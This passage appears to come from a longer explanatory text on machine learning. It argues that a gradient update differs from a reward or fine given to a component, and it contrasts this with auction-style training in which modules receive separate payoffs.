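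A gradient update resembles a reward or punishment in that it depends on results and makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. But the comparison is misleading because the update changes the component directly, whereas a fine changes what a person's choices are worth to them without changing the person. The other components also don't choose the update, although their weights affect its size and direction.

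The problem of the two readers does not arise for the training program either. The program calculates each weight's effect on the loss directly and can adjust both readers in the same step, even if only one of them detected the failure, so neither reader has to predict what the other will do.

Training can give components real rewards if designers assign them separate payoffs, as in the auctions that Chang and colleagues built. A payment there changes what an action is worth to the module that receives it, and the module can respond in later rounds.
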